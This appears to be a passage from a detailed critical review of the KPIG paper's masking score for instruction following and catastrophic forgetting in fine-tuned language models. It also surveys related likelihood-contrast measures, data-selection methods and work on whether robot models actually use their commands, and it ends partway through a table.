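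The same table gives a rough idea of how precise these results are. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the penalty has a twentieth of its usual weight, so the results should be close to those of the ablation with no penalty. But the held-out P-scores are 37.1 and 39.4, and the seen ones are 54.7 and 52.9. Unless the ablation changed something else, differences of about two points can arise for reasons largely unrelated to the method. If so, the 1.3-point fall in held-out performance without masking is too small to interpret. KPIG's lead of about four points over the other replay methods is more convincing.

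### How the settings affect the comparison

He and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the other main settings by the average P-score on seen and held-out tasks, and settled on $\lambda = 0.02$. The held-out tasks contributed no training examples, but they influenced these choices, and the final scores come from the same tasks. For the rival methods, they gave priority to the settings in the original papers. These differences in tuning give KPIG an advantage of unknown size.

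The advantage probably doesn't explain the whole lead. KPIG's held-out P-score is at least two points above those of the two rival replay methods at every value of $\lambda$ in the table from 0.01 upwards, and falls below them only at 0.001. The V-score wasn't used in the selection, so tuning is less likely to have inflated it, although a setting that works well for held-out performance may well work for compliance too.

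A separate set of held-out tasks, not used until the end, would have settled the question. It would also have helped with the amount of replay, where the researchers found another trade-off. Replaying more examples per task improved performance on seen tasks but could harm instruction following and performance on held-out tasks.

### The method in later work

LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is now a weak model, and it is unclear how much of the damage from sequential training a newer model would suffer. The ablations would be worth repeating on a current model, especially with a control that masks other words.

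Later research on forgetting has taken up the replay half of KPIG. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) list KPIG among replay methods and describe it as selecting old examples by information gain. Their summary omits the penalty on masked instructions, although removing that penalty hurt performance on held-out tasks the most in KPIG's ablations.

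Liu and colleagues object that existing methods, including KPIG, rarely examine which of a model's parameters each task relies on. They tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on writing summaries and completing code. The most important parameters overlapped little when they trained separate copies on the two tasks, but the overlap grew when they trained one model on both in sequence. Updates for the second task were therefore likely to disturb parameters that the first relied on. Their method makes smaller updates to those parameters. KPIG constrains what the model predicts but lets every parameter change, so the two approaches could in principle work together.

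## What the score revealed about the trained models

The masking score is useful for judging models only if models with higher scores behave better. He et al. measured saliency inside the model and also compared score and behaviour in three ways: over the course of training, across six wordings of one instruction, and across six models given an instruction with the case of two letters changed. Higher scores generally went with better behaviour. But the comparisons are small, and the last two suggest that the score mostly reflects whether a model gives a permitted answer, which is only part of doing the task.

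### The gain over the course of training

The first comparison tracks each method's gain through the 88 English tasks, one at a time. For the rival methods, the gain began to fall at about step 20 of 88. For KPIG, it went up and down but stayed above its starting value. As the gain declined, P-scores on held-out tasks fell and V-scores rose.

He and colleagues suspect that KPIG's replay rule makes the average gain rise and fall, because practice on the tasks with the lowest gains raises the average when it is low. Once the gain reaches some upper limit, it drifts back towards the untuned model's level. The training loss also fell more smoothly with KPIG, which they attribute to less overfitting on individual tasks.

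But matching curves are weak evidence, because training on a long series of narrow tasks makes a model worse at many things, and almost any measure of quality would decline over the same period. Forgetting alone would also lower the gain, since the score shrinks as the answer's probability falls, even if the key parts still raise that probability by the same proportion.

Comparing tasks at a single step would avoid this problem. If the tasks with the lowest gains also had the most violations, and difficulty didn't explain the pattern, the score would be measuring something specific to instructions. If the gain also falls before the held-out scores do, a developer could use it as an early warning, since computing it takes two passes over each example and no generated text. He and colleagues report only that the trends agree.

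### Six wordings of one task

The second comparison holds the task fixed and varies the instruction. After training, the researchers tested the model on the User and Agent task, one of the seen tasks, using six wordings of the instruction that were new to the model.

| Wording | P-score | V-score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68 | 4 | 0.28 |
| Second | 67 | 14 | 0.22 |
| Third | 68 | 8 | 0.26 |
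| Fourth | 70 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Fifth | 72 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Sixth | 66 | 15 | 0.15 |

He and colleagues report that the gain correlates significantly with both scores. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.83 with the P-score and −0.93 with the V-score, where 1 and −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line. Wordings with a higher gain tended to produce better performance and fewer violations.

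With only six data points, both correlations are imprecise. If the wordings were a random sample, a standard approximation would put the 95% interval at roughly 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation with performance and −0.50 to −0.99 for the correlation with violations. The link with violations is therefore fairly secure for wordings like these, but the link with performance could be anything from negligible to almost perfect.

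The test set is also small, at 100 examples. The P-scores differ by at most six points, or six answers, while the usual formula gives a margin of about nine points either way for a score of 68. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred examples.

The comparison between wordings is more precise than this margin suggests if all six used the same 100 examples, because the difficulty of the examples then cancels out. What matters is how many answers changed. Going from the sixth wording to the fifth, suppose that nine answers became right and three became wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The violations differ more clearly. Even if no example broke the rule under both wordings, chance would produce a split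 as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. (Both figures are a little flattering, since they come from the two most extreme wordings out of six.)

### Permitted answers and right answers

The P-score and V-score in this table aren't independent. The task's only marked constraint is to choose one of the two labels, so the V-score is presumably the percentage of answers that were neither label, and those answers would also count as wrong in the P-score.

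Among answers that used a permitted label, the model was right slightly more often under the two wordings with the lowest gains. With the sixth wording, which had the lowest gain, 66 of 85 such answers were right, or 78%. The second wording, with the next lowest gain, also reached 78%, while the other four were between 71% and 74%. These differences are small, and the conversations that still got a permitted label may have been easier ones. A higher gain went with more reliable use of the two labels, but there is no sign here that it went with a better ability to tell the User from the Agent.

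The size of the gains supports the same conclusion. A model that still guessed evenly between the labels under the masked instruction could gain at most 0.15 from the first token, and much less at an accuracy of about 70%. Five of the six gains are above 0.15. Much of the difference must come from the form of the answer, because under the masked instruction the model often gave neither label or kept writing after giving one.

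This is still relevant to whether models use only part of an instruction, since the permitted labels are a key part and a model should not ignore them. But it limits what the correlations support. He and colleagues conclude that the gain can measure both generalisation and instruction following. The table is decent evidence that it measures instruction following on one familiar task, but little evidence that it measures generalisation.

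### Why the sixth wording scored lowest

The sixth wording has the lowest gain, the lowest P-score and the highest V-score. He and colleagues suggest that it is less concise than the others and has more redundant constraints. They add that the gain may therefore help measure how clearly an instruction defines its task.

For this wording only, GPT-4 left the description of Users and Agents off its list of key parts, which could also explain the low gain. Masking keeps that 37-word sentence and removes just 39 of the 101 words, so the probability of the right answer should fall less than if the sentence were masked too.

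The other five wordings give a rough idea of the size of this effect. A straight line fitted to their gains and V-scores predicts a gain of about 0.21 for a wording with a V-score of 15. A line fitted to their gains and P-scores predicts about 0.23 for a wording with a P-score of 66. The actual gain was 0.15. Five points are too few for a precise prediction, but incomplete masking would make the gain smaller than predicted, as it was here.

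Incomplete masking can't explain the poor P-score and V-score, because the model produced those answers with the full instruction. The wording may well be worse, as the researchers believe, but redundancy doesn't explain the other results very well. The first wording ends with an extra remark that the User may also ask the Agent to cancel events, yet only four answers broke the rule. The second has no such addition and reads much like the third, fourth and fifth, so an extra constraint can't explain its V-score of 14.

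The sixth wording's request for supporting analysis could also have led a model to start with an explanation or add one after the label. Either could count as a violation, and an explanation at the start would lower the probability of "User" or "Agent" as the first token. The gain would then be low because the model had given the requested analysis, which the reference answer lacks. Reading the 15 violating answers would show whether this happened.

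The sixth wording is the most extreme point and has the least comparable mask, but it does not account for the whole pattern. Without it, the correlation is still about 0.83 with the P-score and becomes −0.99 with the V-score. The result for violations is more convincing without the sixth wording, because GPT-4 treated the other five in nearly the same way. The result for performance is less secure, because the approximate interval for five points includes zero.

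A proper test would need many tasks as well as many wordings. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test set of that size, without masking, in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt they made ten related versions, some reworded, some with a harmless constraint added, and some with a changed constraint or task. A model passed a case only if it met the requirements in all ten.

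OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only about 78% under the stricter rule, a relative drop of 18.3%. The drop was 54.7% for an older GPT-3.5 model and 61.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Part of this comes from the rule itself, since a model that passed each version independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. But the ranking of models also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B rising from 17th out of 46 on the original prompts to seventh under the stricter rule. A good score on one wording is therefore an imperfect guide to reliability across several, even for models much newer than LLaMA-2. Computing the gain for each of those versions would show whether it predicts which ones a model fails, and 5,410 prompts would give much stronger evidence than six.

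### Asking for lower-case labels

The third comparison changes what counts as a correct answer. In training, the User and Agent task required a capitalized "User" or "Agent". He and colleagues changed the constraint to lowercase "user" or "agent" and gave the new instruction to six models, one of which was made with LM-Cocktail, which merges separately trained models. The table gives the percentage of each response, and the "Other" column gives the remainder.

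| Model or method | "User" | "Agent" | "user" | "agent" | Other | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 30 | 0.13 |
| All seen tasks at once | 49 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Plain sequential tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.00 |
| LM-Cocktail | 4 | 58 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 0.11 |
| DynaInst (replay by entropy) | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| KPIG | 14 | 8 | 45 | 26 | 7 | 0.19 |

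The model trained on all seen tasks together is the paper's clearest case of half-listening. When the instruction asked for lower-case labels, it still used the old capitalized ones 99% of the time and never complied, although the same model had complied 70% of the time before tuning. Training had fixed the task's usual answers so firmly that changing the instruction had no visible effect on the format. DynaInst also never complied, while KPIG did so 71% of the time.

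The new instruction printed the labels in lower case, and the untuned model usually copied that form. The instruction was therefore clear enough for a model of this size, and the failures appeared only after training. Requiring lower case may still seem fussy, since a person who answered "User" would seem to have understood the instruction.

Newer models fail in the same way. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small models on question-and-answer pairs about new facts. One test prompt was to write a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. Before training, SmolLM3-3B wrote a 155-word letter all in lower case. After training on biomedical questions, it wrote one eight-word sentence that started with a capital. Across the three models and two subject areas, the pass rate on IFEval fell by an average of 45 points.

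*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) uses the term "format specialization" for a model becoming tied to the format of its training task, even where that format is inappropriate. This often happens quickly and may not damage the model's deeper knowledge. *SEFE*, a paper on models that process images as well as text, similarly separates superficial forgetting, where later training spoils the form of the answers, from essential forgetting, where the knowledge itself is lost. The model trained on all tasks at once probably shows superficial forgetting. It divided its answers almost evenly between "User" and "Agent", as a competent model would if the test set were balanced. Plain sequential tuning did more damage, leaving all of the model's answers irrelevant. He and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting of both the task and the original model's abilities.

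The results of Shi and colleagues also help explain why changes in format affect the masking score. Their models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points on average. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, so a model could do well even if it would no longer produce any of the options when answering freely. The masking score instead uses the answer's probability among everything the model could write. When a model shifts towards another format, that probability falls, and the gain can't exceed this lower probability.

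### Obeying the format without doing the task

The untuned model complied almost as often as KPIG, but 69 of its 70 compliant answers were "agent", in lower case as instructed. It probably wasn't distinguishing between the speakers to any useful extent. It could have been only if nearly all the test lines came from the Agent, which is unlikely because the researchers took the distribution of labels into account when they chose test examples.

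It still had the second-highest gain, 0.13. A model can get a score like that without any skill at the task. Suppose it gives "agent" a probability of 0.7 on every example, half the reference answers are "agent" and half "user", and either label has a probability close to zero under the masked instruction. The right answer then has an average probability of 0.35 under the full instruction, and the first token alone yields a gain of 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.105. The key parts led this model to answer "agent", but not to work out who was speaking.

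The model trained on all tasks at once probably identified the speakers much better, judging by its strong results on seen tasks, but its gain was lower because it ignored the requested format. A developer who chose between the two models by their gains would pick the other model, which almost always answers "agent". That might be right if obeying new formats is the priority, but it would be a poor choice for labelling conversations.

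In other rows, the gain follows compliance only loosely. LM-Cocktail complied 24% of the time with a gain of 0.11, only slightly below the untuned model's gain. Three methods never complied, and their gains ranged from 0.00 to 0.07. Gain and compliance tend to rise together across the six models, with a correlation of about 0.89, but no threshold in the table would indicate how often a given model complies.

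KPIG's result is hard to judge in full because He and colleagues do not report how many answers in this test identified the right speaker. If capitalization is ignored, 59% of KPIG's answers named the User and 34% named the Agent, a more balanced split than that of the untuned model or DynaInst. If the test set was evenly split, at least 9% of all KPIG's answers wrongly named the User, and the true figure could be much higher.

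### KPIG and the score it was trained on

KPIG had the highest gain in the letter-case test, and its gain held up best during training. Neither result is surprising, because He and colleagues designed KPIG to widen the gap between the full and masked instructions.

A method with this aim can raise the gain without changing how the model responds to ordinary instructions. If the right label has a probability of 0.7 under the full instruction and 0.5 under the masked one, the gain is 0.06. Lowering the masked probability to 0.2 raises the gain to 0.15, but a user who never sends a masked prompt would notice no difference. KPIG's high gain therefore can't count as separate evidence that it follows instructions better, but its low V-scores and lower-case answers can, because the training loss includes neither.

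The fairest evidence for the score comes from the models that weren't trained to raise it. Without KPIG, the correlation between gain and compliance in the letter-case test is about 0.81 across five models. So the relationship doesn't depend entirely on KPIG, but five models are very little evidence, especially since three of them never complied.

It is also unclear whether KPIG's 71% compliance came from teaching the model to use key words. The untuned model reached 70%, so KPIG may only have preserved an ability that the other methods destroyed. Shi and colleagues preserved a similar ability without masking. They had each model answer a set of general instructions before training, then kept its predictions on those answers close to the original ones during training. IFEval scores fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 45 under ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the same kind of constraint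 to the new factual answers barely helped, and scores still fell by 43 points. Adding Shi and colleagues' method to the letter-case test would show whether KPIG's masks do more than preserve an existing ability.

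## Other scores that compare likelihood with and without the instruction

The masking score is one of several measures that compare an answer's probability with and without some piece of text. Most of the others use logarithms, so one can work out exactly what their averages measure. Researchers have used them to evaluate datasets, choose training examples, correct a model's output during generation, and train robots to follow commands.

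### The log-likelihood gain

The simplest logarithmic version is the log-likelihood gain,

$$g = \log_2 P(y \mid x) - \log_2 P(y \mid \mathrm{mask}(x)).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is measured in bits, and one bit means that including the key parts of the instruction doubles the probability of the reference answer.

If the key parts raise the probability of a one-token answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. If they raise it from 0.001 to 0.02, the gain is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. The masking score ranks these two cases in the opposite order, at 0.12 and 0.0057.

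For a longer answer, the log-likelihood gain is the sum of the gains for each token, weighted equally, so it is more sensitive than the masking score to constraints that apply late in an answer. If the three-word limit on story titles raises the probability of stopping in time from 0.1 to 0.9, the log-likelihood gain rises by 3.17 bits, but the masking score barely changes.

The log-likelihood gain has no upper limit, so a few examples with very large gains can dominate an average. If the model gives the answer a probability of one in a million with the masked prompt and a probability of one with the full prompt, the gain is about 20 bits.

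### What the average gain measures

Let $W$ be the key parts of the prompt, $M$ the rest, and $Y$ the right answer. We assume the examples come from a fixed mix of tasks. A perfect predictor would give each answer its true probability given the prompt it sees, but its average loss would still be above zero if that prompt left some doubt about the answer. This unavoidable loss is the conditional entropy, which is $H(Y \mid M, W)$ for the full prompt and $H(Y \mid M)$ for the masked one.

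A real model has a higher average loss. The excess, $D$, is its prediction error (technically, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities), and it is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(Y \mid M, W)] = H(Y \mid M, W) + D_{\text{full}},$$

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(Y \mid M)] = H(Y \mid M) + D_{\text{mask}}.$$

The average gain is the loss on masked prompts minus the loss on full ones:

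$$\bar{g} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid M) - H(Y \mid M, W)}_{I(Y;\,W \mid M)} + D_{\text{mask}} - D_{\text{full}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y; W \mid M)$ is the average number of bits about the answer that the key parts add for a perfect predictor already given the rest of the prompt. It depends only on the tasks, so differences between models come entirely from the two errors.

For example, suppose half the instructions in a dataset ask for "User" or "Agent" and half ask for the same labels in lower case. The dialogue always makes the speaker obvious, and only the key parts of the instruction specify the letter case, so they carry exactly one bit of information. The table compares four invented models.

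| Model | Right answer, full prompt | Right answer, masked prompt | Masked error (bits) | Full error (bits) | Average gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the case rule, disturbed by masks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Ignores the case rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the case rule, disturbed by masks | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.32 | 1 | 2.32 |

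The model in the last row ignores the letter case, yet its gain is more than twice that of the perfect predictor. The [MASK] symbols usually cause it to write something other than a label, which makes the key parts look more useful than they are.

A model that predicts badly from masked prompts therefore gets an inflated score. The derivation needs logarithms, so it doesn't apply exactly to the masking score, but that score has the same problem. If each label is one token, the masking score at $\alpha = 0.3$ is 0.15 for the perfect predictor and 0.12 for the model in the last row.

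The mix of tasks determines how much of the gain counts as error. He et al. average their score over one task at a time. If a task's instruction never changes, the conditional mutual information is zero and the whole average gain comes from the errors. That gain can still be meaningful, because a model that handles many tasks may need the key parts to identify the task. But the gain could also arise because the masked prompt is unusual, and the average alone can't distinguish these two causes.

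In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained small language models on Wikipedia and deleted words from the earlier part of each passage. When they trained a model on text with these deletions, keeping only the nouns removed just 20% of the usable information that the earlier text added. When they trained a model on complete text and deleted words only at test time, its predictions got much worse. Most of that damage must have come from the unfamiliar form of the text, since a model trained on such text did well.

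One remedy is to train the model both with and without the instruction. In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) measured how much a translation model uses the preceding sentences by the average log-likelihood gain, which they called conditional cross-mutual information. They trained one model to translate both with and without those sentences, so that differences in architecture or random seed couldn't affect the result. The gain for individual examples correlated only moderately (about 0.37) with whether the preceding text enabled the model to choose the right German pronoun for "it".

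They also trained models to increase the gain, using a method that resembles KPIG in reverse. During training, they masked random words in the sentence to be translated and left the preceding text intact, which made that text more useful. At test time, with no words masked, the models used more of the preceding text and translated better.

### Training a separate model on empty inputs

Pointwise V-information reduces the problem of unfamiliar input by training a second model for the baseline. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary inputs with their labels and another on the same labels with an empty string as every input. With $g'$ for the first copy and $g_\varnothing$ for the second, the score for one example is

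$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g_\varnothing[\varnothing](y).$$

The copy trained on empty inputs learns how common each label is, so an empty input at test time doesn't distort its predictions. In the derivation's terms, its baseline error is small.

But this score measures how much a family of models, the $\mathcal{V}$ in the name, can learn to extract from the input, rather than testing one finished model. An encrypted film review still contains the reviewer's opinion, but a model that can't decrypt the review can't use that information. A high score shows that the information is usable, but a particular model in the family may still not use it.

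This makes the measure better suited to finding shortcuts in a dataset than to testing a particular model. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied it to the Stanford NLI dataset, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the first implies the second, the full input provided an average of 1.19 bits of usable information, and the second sentence alone provided 0.57. Nearly half the usable information was therefore available without the first sentence, even though the answer is supposed to depend on it.

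The researchers would have had to train a new model for each word to find the ones that gave away the label, so they instead deleted each word and reran the same model. This is very close to the masking test and has the same weakness.

Conditional V-information is better suited to testing the key parts of an instruction, because it measures what some text adds to information the model already has. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it on a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech. Fifty potentially offensive words provided 0.490 bits about the label on their own and 0.482 bits beyond what the post's overall sentiment provided, so sentiment accounted for almost none of that information. The equivalent for instructions would be to train one model on masked prompts and another on full ones.

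All these methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, which users of commercial models often can't see. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) instead prompts a model to state probabilities. It estimates pointwise mutual information, $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$, which compares the probability of an answer $y$ given an input $x$ with the answer's overall frequency. In one dataset, people read a word and gave the first word that came to mind. For "shove", 94% answered "push", which made up 0.05% of answers overall.

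The best estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.78 with the human data. On two of the three datasets, the main difficulty was estimating how often an answer occurs overall, so the baseline was again a weak point. The method would need further work to serve as a test for half-listening, because it measures associations in human responses and because the probability a model states may differ from how often it would give that answer.

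### Choosing training data by how much the question helps

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, used a similar comparison to choose examples for instruction tuning. Their Instruction-Following Difficulty score, or IFD, is a ratio of losses:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}.$$

Here $L$ is the average cross-entropy per answer token, and $x$ is the whole question, including any input as well as the instruction. (Some researchers compare perplexities instead, where perplexity is the exponential of this average loss.) The length of the answer cancels out, so the score can also be written as

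$$\mathrm{IFD} = 1 - \frac{\log_2 P(y \mid x) - \log_2 P(y)}{-\log_2 P(y)}.$$

The score is the share of the answer's original loss that remains when the question is included. If the question raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is 0.15. If it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.09, the log-likelihood gain is the same, but the score is 0.80 because most of the loss remains.

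Li and colleagues discard examples with scores above 1, where the question makes the answer harder to predict, because they suspect that the question and answer don't match. They keep the highest-scoring examples from the rest. They reason that the model has more to learn from these because the question helps it least.

The researchers tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset. They briefly trained the model on 1,000 varied examples, used it to score the whole dataset, and trained a new model on the top 5%. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers, the new model scored 34.7, against 26.5 for the model trained on everything. Human judges preferred its answers in 49 of 100 comparisons and the other model's in 26. On MMLU, however, it scored about five points lower. Choosing the examples with the lowest IFD scores gave the worst results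 of any selection method they tried.

These results show that the score was useful for selecting data, but not that it measures how hard an instruction is to follow. The highest-scoring examples often ask for a story, a list or an explanation, while the lowest-scoring ones often ask the model to rewrite or edit a sentence. An edited sentence repeats most of the input, so the input makes it easy to predict even if the model barely uses the instruction. Many different stories could fit the same instruction, so the instruction doesn't make any particular one easy to predict. The score therefore partly measures how open-ended a task is. It also can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the input, because the baseline includes neither.

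*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the method with Qwen3.5-4B. It discards examples that score 1 or more and keeps the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million examples.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares IFD and several other selection methods with training on the full data. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on all the data consistently did better on the explicit constraints in IFEval. Picking examples where the instruction currently helps least does not seem to be a good way to teach a model to follow instructions.

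### Contrasting two instructions during generation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, used the comparison to change a model's answers without any further training. At each step, their method runs the model twice on the same input and the same answer so far, once with the true instruction and once with a distorted one. With $z_t$ and $\tilde{z}_t$ for the two scores of a candidate token $t$ before the softmax, it chooses the token with the highest value of

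$$z_t - \epsilon \tilde{z}_t.$$

The researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 0.3. With $p(t)$ and $\tilde{p}(t)$ for the corresponding probabilities, this is the same as choosing the token with the highest value of

$$(1 - \epsilon)\log p(t) + \epsilon\,[\log p(t) - \log \tilde{p}(t)].$$

The bracketed term is the token's log-likelihood under the true instruction minus its log-likelihood under the distorted one. The method therefore favours tokens that are probable under the true instruction and less probable under the distorted one.

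Suppose a model gives "User" a probability of 0.55 and "Agent" 0.45 under the true instruction, but 0.8 and 0.2 under a distorted one. Ordinary decoding picks "User", but Instructive Decoding picks "Agent" because the true instruction more than doubles its probability while making "User" less likely.

Kim and colleagues distorted the instruction in four ways: they cut and shuffled it, removed it, replaced it with random words, or replaced it with an instruction to do the opposite. They tested each distortion on 119 held-out Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, without worked examples. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for ordinary decoding and for two of the distortions. The Tk-Instruct and OpenSNI models were trained on other tasks from the same dataset, while T0 and Alpaca were trained on different data.

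| Model | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with no instruction | Contrast with "opposite" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| OpenSNI, 7B | 48.1 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| T0, 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| Alpaca, 7B | 23.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

The method improved every model's overall score, by almost eight points for Alpaca but by less than 1.5 for the models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. The gains were smaller when the prompt included two worked examples. Distortions that hurt performance more when used alone also tended to improve it more when used as a contrast.

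The predictions of these older models evidently contained information about the instruction that ordinary decoding didn't fully use. But the contrast also corrects a bias towards one answer whatever the prompt, which can raise a score even if the model understands the instruction no better. On two-choice tasks, for example, the 3B Tk-Instruct model often gave a single label, such as "True", and the contrast made its answers more balanced. The method also lowered some scores. With the "opposite" instruction, OpenSNI's score on word analogies fell from 43.3 to 34.6.

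Kim and colleagues did not try masking only the key parts. Doing so would show whether emphasising the contribution of those words is enough to improve the answers.

### When the scene already gives away the command

Robotics researchers have found a similar problem. A vision-language-action model produces movements from a camera image and a command in words. If its training data shows a chest of drawers only with the command to open a drawer, the model can learn to open a drawer whenever it sees the chest and ignore the command.

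Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, say that avoiding this requires the command to contain information about the right action that the scene does not. They write this information as $I(a; \ell \mid o)$, the conditional mutual information between the action $a$ and the command $\ell$ given the observation $o$. This is the same quantity as in the derivation above, with the action as the answer, the command as the key parts and the camera image as the rest of the prompt.

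Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that this information can't exceed the uncertainty about the command once the model has seen the scene. The equivalent limit for text is

$$I(Y; W \mid M) \le H(W \mid M).$$

If the rest of the prompt identifies the task, as the unusual tag in the film conversation task may, $H(W \mid M)$ is close to zero. The key parts then add almost no information, and ordinary training does very little to make a model use them. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) make the same argument about robots. *APT* attributes the problem to having many camera frames for each command, an imbalance much like the one in Super-NaturalInstructions.

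CAST addresses this by attaching several commands to the same scene, each with a different action. Given a recorded scene, a vision-language model proposes other things the robot could have done, such as turning towards a different table. A simpler model, trained on basic commands like "turn left", then supplies the movements. Human judges found only about 70% of the new labels accurate, but Glossop and colleagues report that training on them gave a 27% improvement across 27 navigation tasks over a model trained without them.

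Their tests with a robot arm match the condition more directly. When the scene contained other objects that the command could have referred to, the new training data doubled the success rate. Without such objects, the two models did about equally well, because the scene alone showed what to do.

Lian and colleagues tested how much commands matter by training a model without them. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with commands. On LIBERO Goal, a benchmark where the same scene can call for different tasks, the rates were 9.8% and 97.4%. Unfamiliar input can't explain the first model's failures, because it had never trained with commands. The near tie on the tabletop tasks shows that commands are hardly necessary there, though the model trained with commands may still use them. The 97.4% on LIBERO Goal shows that ordinary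 training can teach a model to use commands when the training scenes are ambiguous.

LangForce includes the log-likelihood gain in its training objective. By Bayes' rule, the amount by which a command raises the log-probability of an action equals the amount by which the action raises the log-probability of the command. LangForce computes the second quantity by comparing how well the model predicts the command with and without information about the action. The model could increase this difference just by getting worse at predicting the command without the action, so Lian and colleagues stop that term from updating the model. KPIG's penalty on masked predictions guards against the same shortcut.

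LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated test that looks quite different from the training scenes. A change to the model's architecture added 2.3 points by itself, so most of the improvement came from the new way of training.

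## Training and testing with most of the instruction removed

The log-likelihood gain and similar measures track the probability of a given answer. A cruder experiment is to remove most of the instruction and count how many tasks a model still gets right. Some researchers remove the text before training and others after it, which affects what the result means.

### Cutting definitions down to the labels

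Kung and Peng tested how much of the benefit of instruction tuning depends on the meaning of the task definitions. They compared the original definitions of the English tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions with empty definitions and with simplified ones that keep only the permitted answers.

One task presents a short story with two possible middles and asks which of them makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition, "Label: 1. Label: 2.", doesn't mention the story or indicate that the right answer is the middle that makes it incoherent. Tasks with free-form answers, such as writing a question about a passage, have no labels to keep, so their simplified definitions are blank.

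The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on each version and tested it with the same version. The model trained on simplified definitions did almost as well as the one trained on the originals, measured by exact matches on classification tasks and ROUGE-L on generative ones. This held from 10 to 800 training instances per task. Its best ROUGE-L score was 52.8, higher than the 48 scored by Wang and colleagues' model of the same size. A similar experiment with T0, on its own training data, gave 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with full ones.

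The model with full definitions did score slightly higher in ROUGE-L on classification tasks, because ROUGE-L gives credit for partly correct answers. One task that contributed to this lead asks what a number in a sentence refers to. Its definition contains the word "reference" eight times, and 94% of the right answers consist of the label "REFERENCE" plus some text from the input. Neither model got any of these answers exactly right, but the model with full definitions used the label 55% of the time and the other model only 4%. The definition clearly affected the answers, though perhaps only because it repeats a word.

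All the prompts in this comparison still contained two worked examples. Kung and Peng therefore removed one of two sources of information about the task and kept the examples, which Wang and colleagues had found to be the stronger source.

### How much guessing explains

Guessing a permitted label at random gets $1/k$ of the answers right on a task with $k$ labels, which averages 42.6% over the held-out classification tasks. The untuned T5 model got 12.8%. After tuning on one instance of each training task, about 750 examples in all, it got 43%.

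Nearly all of that improvement came from the form of the answers, as the share that used a permitted label rose from 27% to 97%. Among those answers, about 47% were right before tuning (12.8 out of 27) and 44% afterwards (43 out of 97). The model had learned to give one of the options, but there is no sign that it got better at choosing between them. The few well-formed answers before tuning may have come from easier tasks, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points above guessing, so longer training did teach the model more than the answer format.

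A model can also score badly because its answers are in the wrong format. T0 got 34% on the same classification tasks, which is worse than guessing, because only 65% of its answers used a permitted label. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, it got 51.3%. The same restriction raised the score of a T5 model trained on ten instances per task from 44.3% to only 47.1%. T0 was therefore the better classifier, even though it scored ten points lower without the restriction.

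### Needing the words and using them

Kung and Peng's main experiment changes the definitions in both training and testing. It shows that a model can score nearly as well without full definitions, but not that a model trained on full definitions ignores them. One model might rely on the definition and another on the worked examples, and both could get the same score. To find out what a trained model uses, a researcher has to remove words from the definition after training, as the masking test does.

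| Definitions in training | Definitions in testing | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Cut | A model can learn to do without the missing words |
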